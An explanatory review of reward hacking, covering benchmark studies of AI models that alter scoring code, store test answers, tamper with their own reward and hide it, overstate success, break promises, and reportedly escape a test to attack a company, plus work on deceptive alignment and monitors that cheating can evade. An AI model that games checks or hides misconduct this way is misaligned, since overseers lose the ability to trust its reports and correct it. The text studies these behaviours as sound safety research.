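Another approach is to trust the proxy less where its scores are uncertain. Developers can train several reward models on the same task and score each answer pessimistically, for instance by taking the lowest of the models' scores. If three models give one answer 5, 5 and 5 and another 9, 8 and 1, this rule favours the first answer, even though the second has the higher average. Coste and colleagues found that such *ensembles* of reward models reduce overoptimization. Laidlaw and colleagues followed their set-up in the chatbot test.

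*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) gives a reward less weight when an agent's several estimates of future reward disagree, or when the people rating its behaviour do. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in grid worlds and simulated robot tasks. Computer programs simulated the raters, so the result is weak evidence about human ratings of a large language model. The method also relies on errors being largest where the estimates or raters disagree. If every rater likes flattery, every reward model in an ensemble may confidently overrate it, and then even the lowest score will be too high.

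Penalties on *side effects* deal with things the proxy leaves out, such as the vase that a cleaning robot knocks over. Krakovna and colleagues proposed penalizing an agent for making states harder to reach than they would have been by default. A broken vase can't become whole again, so the agent is penalized for breaking it even if the proxy doesn't mention vases. Turner and colleagues instead penalize changes in how well the agent could pursue other goals. Unlike Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proposal to hold every omitted attribute fixed, these penalties don't require a list of attributes. However, they can also discourage large changes that people want, and the designer has to choose the default to compare against.

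### The tie to the reference policy

All these methods face much the same objection: a system that must stay close to a reference policy can't do much that the policy wouldn't do. Suppose people would come up with a particular plan to cure a disease only once in a billion attempts. To choose that plan reliably, a quantilizer needs q to be about one in a billion. Its limit on expected harm is then a billion times the harm expected from the reference policy, which is too loose to rule anything out. Side-effect penalties and ensembles are tied less directly to a reference policy, but penalties still favour the default course of events, and ensembles favour the kinds of answer that people have already compared.

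One reply is that many useful tasks don't require anything so rare. The post *when to use quantilization* lists three assumptions that must hold: doing somewhat better than a human demonstrator is enough, the demonstrations or the utility function convey everything important, and the system doesn't lose rare hidden benefits that people would have produced. The post calls these assumptions unrealistic for a fully general, autonomous system and leaves open whether important narrower tasks meet them.

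In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, training with a χ² penalty on visit counts achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose tasks. In the pandemic task it achieved only 11%, and even the best penalty achieved only 21%. The improvement lost by staying close to the reference policy therefore depends heavily on how close that policy already is to good behaviour. This favours language models, whose reference policies can already write good answers, at least for tasks where such answers are fairly common.

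After one round of training, developers could also make the improved policy the new reference and train again. But each round of quantilizing at q = 0.01 can make a disaster up to 100 times as likely, so two rounds could raise its probability from one in a million to one in a hundred per decision. The second round is as safe as the first only if people check the new reference policy, including its rare behaviour, well enough to trust it.

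A quantilizer's tie to its trusted distribution can also make it safer. An agent that only has to reach a satisfactory score might do so by building another agent that maximizes the score. MIRI points out that a quantilizer would rarely do this if the trusted distribution made such delegation very unlikely. This protection would be weaker if the distribution came from a language model that had learned from people who routinely delegate work to powerful AI agents.

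## Automatic graders for reasoning models and agents, from 2024

Penalties and reference policies limit the damage a faulty reward model can do, but some tasks need no reward model. A program can score the answer to a maths problem by comparing it with the known solution, or score code by running it against tests. Developers call these scores *verifiable rewards*. Since 2024 they have been central to training *reasoning models*, which write out their working at length before they answer, and *agents*, which use tools such as a command line to carry out tasks over many steps.

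### Rewards that a program can check

In one round of training, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and a program gives each attempt 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. A common training algorithm then subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempts end up with 0.75 each and the failed ones with −0.25. The algorithm adjusts the network to make the text of the successful attempts more likely and the text of the failed ones less likely. If all eight attempts succeed, or all fail, every adjusted score is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem.

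Agents can learn in the same way, although one attempt may involve hundreds of commands. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents keep building on their own code, gives a reward of 1 for a step only if the code passes every check. When a step asks for faster code, the reward is

r = c × v

where c is 1 if the outputs are still correct, and v is 1 if the speed-up beats that of a reference solution. Code that is fast but wrong gets 0 × 1 = 0.

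There were good reasons to expect such rewards to solve the problems with reward models. A reward model becomes unreliable on answers unlike those that people compared to train it, but a program that checks whether two numbers are equal is as accurate on a strange answer as on an ordinary one, and flattery doesn't affect it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen team at Alibaba, says that developers widely regard test results as the most reliable reward for software tasks. It also describes an old intuition in computing that checking a solution is easier than finding one. The Qwen team thinks this is no longer true of coding agents, which can now easily produce complex programs that are hard to check.

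Even in mathematics, the reward depends only on what the program checks. An attempt that reaches the right number by guessing gets the same reward, 0.75, as one with a sound argument.

### Tests sample the specification

Tests check a program on only some of the inputs its specification covers, and the tests themselves can be wrong. To make training tasks, the Qwen team takes a change that programmers made to a real project and separates the repair from the tests that came with it. The tests must fail before the repair and pass after it. This shows that the tests detect some effect of the repair, but that effect may not be what the written instructions ask for. Some instructions were only a few words long or referred to private discussions. Some tests checked an unrelated feature or required the original programmers' spelling mistakes.

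The tests can therefore fail correct solutions and pass incorrect ones. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) cites studies that found both errors in similar tests. The Qwen team also found that faulty tasks were much more common among those its model never solved, so a task that looks hard may only be faulty. Removing the faulty tasks improved the trained model's results on two benchmarks and made little difference on a third.

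Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how much good tests can miss. They gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small program that reads data files to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own. Hidden tests combined the same features, as the specification said users would. The measure is

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

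The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap for Anthropic's Claude Code was between 43 and 48 percentage points, depending on how it searched for solutions. Gaps were larger on longer programs. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Doubling a program's features from 10 to 20 raises the number of pairs that might interact from 45 to 190. SpecBench's long tasks had about nine times as much code as its short ones but almost the same number of visible tests (an average of 54 for long tasks and 53 for short ones). Some of the growth in the gap may therefore come from having fewer visible tests relative to the amount of code.

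Few of the failures were deliberate. One agent built a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its features worked individually but shared too little information to work together. The clearest deliberate failure was a supposed compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) that just stored the answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure chose the version with stored answers because its visible score was higher.

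### Models that grade by a rubric

For many tasks, nobody can write adequate tests. A web page may run without errors and still have unreadable text or a button that does nothing. Developers have a language model grade such work against a *rubric*, a list of things that good work should do. If a page meets 18 of 24 items, its reward might be 0.75. For broader behaviour, they may use a *constitution*, a written set of principles such as honesty and avoiding harm. The grading model can replace a human rater by picking whichever of two answers follows the principles better.

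The Qwen team tested rubrics averaging 26 items each on 671 web design tasks. The scores ranked eight models much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.91 for two grading models. But when comparing individual pages, the graders agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. Averaging over hundreds of tasks can hide many errors in single scores, which matters for training because it rewards one output at a time.

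Models can also learn what the grader scores highly. When the Qwen team used graders that looked at source code and static screenshots, the model in training wrote longer and longer code, which raised its score. A static screenshot can't show whether a form works or a menu opens, so the team had a program click through each web page and gave the grader a recording of what happened. Code length then stayed stable and test scores were higher. This grader is still a proxy, since the program tries only some of the actions a visitor might take.

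Rubrics and constitutions can also inherit the faults of whoever writes them, as when the judge's emphasis on supportiveness made a model more sycophantic.

### The same model at 1% and at 92%

In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 had cheated on its tests by trying to alter the scoring code, find the stored answers or exploit other flaws in the tasks. The model did so in 0.7% of runs on one set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on a smaller set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on the research tasks because it could see the whole scoring program, or because the tasks were harder.

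Earlier cases of reward hacking, such as the boat in CoastRunners, involved agents that had no knowledge of what their designers wanted. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans fitted the user's intentions, it answered no every time. But on some other tasks, it reliably said that its cheating was acceptable.

*ImpossibleBench* measures cheating without judging each run, by using tests that contradict the specification. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) either changed the expected result of one test or added a test that conflicted with an existing one. They told models to follow the specification, so any model that passed all the tests had disobeyed its instructions. The tasks were short programming problems and repairs to real software projects.

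*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used 154 hard programming problems that agents could solve honestly or cheat on by tampering with the tests or memorizing the answers. Nine turned out to be ambiguous or to have faulty tests. Both studies tested OpenAI's GPT-5, and its results depended heavily on the conditions.

| Task | Conditions | GPT-5's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| EvilGenie | Clear problems | 0.7% (1 of 145) |
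| EvilGenie | Ambiguous or faulty problems | 44% (4 of 9) |
| ImpossibleBench, short problems | One wrong test, strict instructions | 2.9% |
| ImpossibleBench, short problems | Conflicting tests, loose instructions | 92% |
| ImpossibleBench, short problems | Conflicting tests, strict instructions | 1% |
| ImpossibleBench, real projects | One wrong test, strict instructions | 76% |
| ImpossibleBench, real projects | Conflicting tests, strict instructions | 54% |
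| ImpossibleBench, real projects | Conflicting tests, strict instructions and an option to stop | 9% |

A model's cheating rate therefore means little without a description of the task. The high rates come from tasks where honest work could not pass, so they are poor estimates of how often the model cheats in everyday use. But programmers do write faulty tests, as the Qwen team found, so an agent doing real work will sometimes have to choose between cheating and failing the tests.

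### Telling models not to cheat

METR added different instructions to one of the research tasks and ran o3 20 times with each. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for MIRI, reproduces the results.

| Added instruction | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
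| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help research on Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

The difference between 80% and 70% is only two runs out of 20, so METR had no good evidence that any of these instructions helped. But the test covered only one model, on one task where it cheated unusually often.

Later studies found larger effects. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The strictest prompt, which listed prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more under the anti-cheating prompts. In ImpossibleBench, the strict instructions told models to stop and explain if the tests were wrong. On short problems, these instructions reduced o3's rate from over 85% to 33% and GPT-5's to 1%. On real projects, a similar change had much less effect, lowering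 GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

Giving a model an acceptable way to fail can reduce cheating more than forbidding it does. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by asking for human help, o3's cheating rate on real projects fell from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, found a similar split between developers. Models from OpenAI and xAI gamed their tasks much less when they had the option to give up, but the others gamed theirs as much as before or slightly more. Telling models not to use the specific exploit in each task reduced gaming by every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose rate was already low. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that designers can rarely be so specific, because they don't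 know every exploit in advance.

### What reasoning training adds

The same study is among the best evidence that training on verifiable rewards makes models more likely to game a specification. It used eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding. In one, a sales assistant is short of its quota and can reach it only by recording invalid sales. In another, one of the files that should describe the task is empty, and the model can either report this or make up an answer in the right format.

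The researchers compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, the second model was the first with more reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of gaming was higher in the second model of every pair, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. On average, it rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others. Much of this training uses coding problems, so the models may have learned to exploit tests during training. But part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat.

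Letting a trained model think for longer had a weaker effect. All six models tested at both low and high reasoning effort gamed more at high effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model gamed less with more reasoning in at least one setting. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as with low or high effort.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on multi-step work such as analysing logs and speeding up code. Honest solutions were always available, and a separate check recorded whether the agent had taken an illegitimate shortcut. The share of cases with such shortcuts ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same pretrained network as R1-Zero but learned mainly from examples of good answers. All of the two models' later training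 differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, but the gap was similar in all four kinds of task.

Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits but the same opportunities to cheat. The cheating rate rose for all 13 models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it rose from 0% to 1.8%, an increase too small to be significant on its own, and for o3 from 11.8% to 19.6%. Low rates on easy tasks are therefore weak evidence about how a model will behave on harder ones.

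### Do more capable models cheat more?

Findings differ on whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. According to Rogero, the coding company Cursor also found more cheating in more capable models, except among OpenAI's GPT models. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite in SpecBench, where stronger models had smaller gaps.

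The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. In SpecBench, a weak model may pass the simple tests and fail the combined ones without cheating, which gives it a large gap. In ImpossibleBench, a weak model may have a low cheating rate because it can't pass the tests even by cheating. Greater ability would therefore shrink the gap in SpecBench and raise the cheating rate in ImpossibleBench, even if every model were equally inclined to cheat.

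Thaman's results make it doubtful that capability is the main cause of cheating. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate, at 88.5%, and never cheated on the standard tasks. OpenAI's o3 was almost as successful, at 87.9%, but cheated in 11.8% of cases. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also saw no clear trend with capability in its cybersecurity tests, and thinks that training methods matter a lot. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time.

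A trend in cheating could also depend on whether the tasks get harder as the models improve. Gabor and colleagues saw less cheating in newer reasoning models from Anthropic, but noted that the models might now cheat on harder tasks than the ones they tested. Thaman's harder versions support this possibility. People give better models harder work, so the rate of cheating in real use could stay level while the rate on a fixed benchmark falls.

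METR's (2026) estimate of the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how cheating was scored. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that it completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when attempts to cheat counted as failures and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. METR considered neither figure a robust measure of what the model could do. It had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In AISI's tests, however, the model cheated at a similar rate to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, its rate was 12.6% over 475 runs, compared with 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 11.4% for GPT-5.5.

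In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published, in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the rates at which 20 models cheated on ordinary agent tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes what the company counts as cheating. In one case, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

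| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids | Highest rate of any public model tested with that set-up, for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| SpecBench | Any shortfall on hidden tests compared with visible ones, whatever the cause | Smaller gaps for stronger models, but none at zero |
| Gray Swan | Interfering with the scoring, meeting a goal by means that defeat its purpose, or doing something off limits | From 0.8% to 62.8% of runs |

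These results can all be true because they count different things. The database that failed most of its hidden tests would count against its agent in SpecBench but not at METR, because the agent broke no rule. Gray Swan counts the deleted file, although deleting it exploited no flaw in a scoring program and was more like a cleaning robot knocking over a vase.

Gray Swan's figures are good evidence that current models differ enormously in how often they cheat, and that a very capable model can have a low cheating rate on such tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0%, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash's, so even models from the same developer can differ widely. Gray Swan's figures aren't evidence that cheating has declined since GPT-5.6 Sol, because METR used different tasks and a different definition of cheating. METR also warned that if later models misbehaved much less, the reason might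 be that they had learned to avoid detection.

### Cheating outside the benchmarks

Ordinary coding sessions usually have no hidden tests, so researchers must judge them by reading what the agent did. Rogero describes a 2026 study in which the research organization Transluce searched real sessions for agents overstating their success or weakening the checks on their work. Both behaviours were common, and nearly 2% of the sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case.

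In the most serious known case, in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out onto the internet during a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to find the answers to an evaluation.

### Better tests, and monitors

Restrictions work well against known shortcuts. Thaman protected the grading files, limited what agents could read and added stricter checks, which together cut the average cheating rate from 6.5% to 0.8% while the agents' success rate stayed about the same. Zhong and colleagues nearly eliminated successful cheating by hiding the tests, but the agents then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored their performance on those tasks but left other ways to cheat.

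Adding more tests has a less predictable effect. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task, as the agent struggled to satisfy a larger set of demands. Held-out tests can also miss cheating. In EvilGenie, some programs that relied on unsound shortcuts passed the held-out tests, and a language model that read the code was better at spotting them.

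The Qwen team added a monitor that reviewed everything an agent did during training and penalized the agent for suspicious behaviour, such as looking up an existing solution. Without the monitor, runs that retrieved a solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% of all runs, so the tests alone would have encouraged agents to look up solutions. The table averages the results over three benchmarks.

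| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no suspicious behaviour | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with suspicious behaviour | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at test results would have preferred the first model, although it solved far fewer tasks honestly. However, the monitor was also used to flag suspicious passes, so any cheating it missed is counted as honest work. During training, the team kept looking for new tricks and updating the monitor to catch them. They concluded that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves.

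Penalizing the exploits a monitor detects also rewards the ones it misses. METR cites work by OpenAI in which training against exploits sometimes led models to cheat in ways that were harder to detect. METR recommends using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring program and then repairing them, so that the exploit no longer earns reward and training is less likely to teach the model to hide it. Repairs take more work than penalties and require someone to understand each exploit well enough to remove it.

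## Does a trained system pursue its reward?

A developer could fix every flaw in a grader and still not know what goal the trained model pursues. A coding agent that has passed thousands of sound tests may have learned to write correct programs, to repeat routines that worked before, or to find out what the grader checks and supply that. All three earn full marks in training, but they may lead to very different behaviour on an unfamiliar task, or when the agent believes nobody is checking.

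### A different goal that scored well

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that training selects networks by what they do, so it can produce any internal objective that leads to good behaviour on the training tasks. Natural selection similarly favoured people who left many descendants, but people want food, comfort and friendship, and many use contraception.

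One of their examples is a cleaning robot whose designers correctly reward it for a clean floor, unlike the robot with the tipping loop, whose reward was faulty. The cleaning robot might still learn the goal of sweeping dusty floors, which does no harm until it finds a way to make a floor dusty again. Another robot with the same reward might learn to gather dust in its vacuum cleaner, and later vacuum up the soil in a potted plant.

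Hubinger and colleagues also described *deceptive alignment*, which would be harder to detect. A system with some other goal might understand that training will change it if it scores badly. It would then have a reason to score well until training ended and to pursue its own goal afterwards.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and gaps to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, and rewarded it for getting the coin. They then moved the coin to a random place in each level. The agent still dodged the monsters and cleared the gaps, but it often ran past the coin to the right-hand end.

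As with the robot that learned to clean carpets, a better reward would not have helped. As long as the coin is always at the right-hand end, an agent that heads for coins and one that heads right visit the same states equally often, so any reward function gives them the same return. The agent that training produces then depends on which behavior is easier for the network to learn, and running right is probably easier than looking for a small coin.

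Changing the training levels does help. Suppose the coin is placed randomly in 2% of them, and the agent that runs right touches it by chance in 40% of those. That agent gets the coin in 98% + 0.8% = 98.8% of all levels and the coin-seeker gets it in 100%, so training can now favour the coin-seeker, though only slightly. Langosco and colleagues found that randomizing the coin's position in a small share of the training levels made the failure considerably rarer.

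Shah and colleagues found goal misgeneralization in other systems. One agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. It trained alongside an expert that knew the order, and it learned to follow the expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner and collected penalties. Another agent gathered apples and could pick up shields to protect itself from monsters that chased it. Its training episodes were short, so monsters were nearly always present. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone.

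The failure doesn't require reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model, sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. In each one, the model asked for two unknown values before it answered. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked what 6 was.

Researchers set up most of these coincidences on purpose, so the cases don't show how common the failure is. The pneumonia classifier that learned to recognize hospitals is an exception. The researchers also knew what to vary, while a developer has to notice that the coin is always on the right before they can randomize its position.

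### Reward as a way of changing habits

Many discussions of AI risk assumed that a capable enough agent would come to want reward itself. The alignment researcher Alexander Turner disputed this in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), starting from what reward does inside a training algorithm. In a basic algorithm,

change in the network = step size × reward × (direction that makes the chosen action more likely)

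Suppose a robot is equally likely to pick up litter or ignore it. It picks the litter up and receives a reward of 1. With a step size of 1, the algorithm raises the network's score for picking up litter by 0.5 and lowers its score for ignoring it by 0.5, which raises the chance of picking up litter from 50% to 73%. A reward of 0 would have changed nothing. The reward is only a multiplier in this calculation, and the network doesn't have to receive it as an input. After training, the robot may still pick up litter even if it gets no reward.

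Turner then imagined that a person gives the reward by pressing a button, and that the robot learns this. The robot could seize the button, but its past rewards strengthened the computations its network was running when it picked up litter, such as recognizing a can and reaching for it. Thoughts about the button played no part in those successes, so training never strengthened them. Turner concluded that reward shapes an agent's motives without necessarily becoming one of them, though he expected capable agents to develop a weaker, secondary concern for reward.

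The boat in CoastRunners, which had no concept of a score, fits this account well.

The argument depends on what the agent was thinking about when it earned its reward. Language models differ from the robot here because they have read about graders, tests and reinforcement learning before they receive their first reward. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that training a model on documents that discussed the model's tendency to hack, without demonstrating any hacks, could raise or lower its rate of hacking.

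If a model reasons about what the tests check and then passes them, training strengthens that reasoning too. A routine for sorting lists helps earn reward only on tasks that involve sorting, whereas working out what the grader rewards can help on nearly every task.

### Acting on beliefs about the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines a model as *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. The definition covers both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that uses that approval to protect some other goal, as in deceptive alignment.

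Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, uses four cases to distinguish them. Three involve a coding model that could write the expected test answers into its program.

| | Reward hacking | No reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The model concludes that writing in the answers would earn more reward, and does so | The model decides that a grader would probably catch this, and refrains |
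| No reward-seeking | The boat circles the lagoon | The model solves the task without thinking about reward |

A test that only counts cheating can't distinguish the two models in the right-hand column, and more varied training may not separate them either. Moving the coin exposes an agent that has learned to run to the right, but a reward-seeker that correctly predicts what the grader will reward earns full reward in every environment the developers add.

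Some models reason openly about graders. In one test, a user asked a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, while a stray block of data indicated that the grader rewarded even ones. The checkpoint gave an even number. Højmark and colleagues chose that transcript for its clarity, but a broader analysis by OpenAI in March 2026 found that such reasoning became more common during o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of runs in which the model mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it had not trained on alignment tasks. Longer reasoning did not explain the trend, since in a task about falsifying logs, reasoning about oversight increased while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same.

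A model's written reasoning is an incomplete guide to what drives its choices. By the time OpenAI released o3, reasoning about oversight in the log task had fallen from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not tell whether the model had learned to behave well for better reasons or had stopped mentioning its old ones. In a task with an impossible coding problem, reasoning about oversight fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

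### The grader gap

Højmark and colleagues therefore measured whether changing a model's beliefs about the grader changes its behavior. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is unreliable, because a model may recognize that it is being tested. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 recognized the test and wrote its code in the style the user preferred.

The researchers instead gave the model the belief through further training. They wrote a description of a fictional world in which, for example, OpenAI's automatic grader gives higher scores to code that uses list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python), while users prefer ordinary loops. A language model expanded this description into thousands of memos, news articles and academic papers. The documents describe what the grader rewards and what users prefer, but never show an AI system acting on this information, so the model being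 trained has no such behaviour to imitate.

One copy of the model trains on these documents. A second copy trains on documents in which the grader prefers loops and users prefer list comprehensions. Both copies then solve the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses list comprehensions. For any feature f, with a grader G and an opposing party D,

grader gap = rate of f (G prefers f, D prefers the opposite) − rate of f (G prefers the opposite, D prefers f)

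If the copies use list comprehensions in 90% and 30% of their programs, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both the grader and users has a gap of 0, and one that sides with users has a negative gap.

The opposing party was added because early trials described only one party's preferences, and a model could assume that others shared them. A model might learn that the grader likes list comprehensions, infer that users probably like them too, and write them to please users. One model that Højmark and colleagues had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required list comprehensions and concluded that the leadership must want them as well.

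When averaging over many tasks, they measured the gap in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because a rate close to 0% or 100% can't move much further toward that limit. A rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 95% to 98.1% both count as a gap of about 1.

### Checking the measure on known models

Højmark and colleagues tested whether the gap reflects what a model is trying to satisfy. They trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version's gaps favoured the party it had learned to please. For the version trained to please the grader, the gap between the grader and users was 81 points for list comprehensions.

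The results were less clear on three other sets of coding tasks, where the version meant to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to its training. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and separate checks had shown that the user-pleasing version had learned its role least well. That is plausible, but the documents about the grader may also have been more persuasive. Such a bias would affect the size of any single gap, but it would not explain a change between two models trained on the same documents.

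Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, supplied a test of that kind. It had trained two models on coding tasks where they could earn reward by altering the test files, and both had learned to do so. On short Python tasks, the average grader gap for list comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version trained to hack, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently judged that Kimi K2.5 learned a weaker tendency to hack.

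The documents contained nothing about altering test files, and choosing a list comprehension over a loop isn't cheating. The increase is therefore good evidence that the gpt-oss-120b model had learned something broader than a trick for passing tests.

### Measuring the gap during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from OpenAI's o3 run. For three matters of coding style, they compared the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law in every possible pair, which required training 36 separate copies of each checkpoint. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the grader's advantage over every other party grew from the early to the late checkpoints. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the model had not just become more responsive to authority in general. The growth was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about broken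 promises, but uncertain for some pairings on two other sets.

They also ran the test with honesty in place of coding style. In the broken-promises task, a model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then finds that it can't complete the work without that tool. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse.

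| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke its promise when the grader wanted honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise only 9% of the time when it had read that the company's leaders wanted the task finished. It kept its promise when its grader seemed to want that, so the low rate is weak evidence of good behaviour. Without any documents, it broke its promise close to 87% of the time. In the task about falsifying logs, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

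These checkpoints come from a single training run and had no safety training, so their rates don't describe the o3 that people used. The tasks were also mostly short. Højmark and colleagues had to revise the documents many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a gap near zero in a new model might only mean that the documents hadn't worked.

### What remains of Turner's argument

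Turner's description of reward as acting on a network only by changing it still holds, and the CoinRun agent shows that a system trained on a reward can learn to do something else. But his expectation that concern for reward would stay secondary looks weaker for language models after long reinforcement learning. In the broken-promises task, what the late checkpoint did depended largely on its beliefs about the grader, even when its developers wanted it to do the opposite.

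The evidence does not show that the model valued reward for its own sake. A model could use the grader's preferred kind of loop out of habit and still have a large grader gap. Neither the style tests nor the honesty tests gave the model a chance to seize the reward computation, which Turner's robot declined to do.

### How learned cheating spreads

Training that rewards one kind of cheating can lead to other kinds. For Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious loopholes. The model could exploit an early task by flattering a user's political views and a later one by altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. The researchers then gave it access to the code that computed its own reward, a situation it had not met in training. It rewrote the reward in only 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%), and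 in 7 of those it also tried to hide what it had done. A model without this training never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials. The researchers had designed the sequence of tasks to encourage cheating.

In a more realistic case, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*) trained models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks with known loopholes and gave them hints about how to exploit the loopholes. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models that learned to cheat on code also began to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment* because training on a narrow fault produces broad misbehaviour.

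Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They took 103 programming problems, made the tests wrong, and told the model about two tricks: writing in the expected answers, and ending the program before any test could run. The models that learned to hack eventually did so in nearly every attempt. They then scored each model on ten kinds of misbehaviour unrelated to the coding problems. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop the company installing a system that monitors its internal activity. In another, it could invent a violation by a human colleague so that the company would expand the model's role. Misbehaviour rose as the models began to hack, but it did not rise in models trained on a repaired version of the tasks.

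Reward-seeking alone may not have this effect. OpenAI ran some of the tests by MacDiarmid and colleagues on o3's training run and found no misaligned answers, even though reasoning about graders had become common. Successful reward hacking had stayed very rare in that run.

### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

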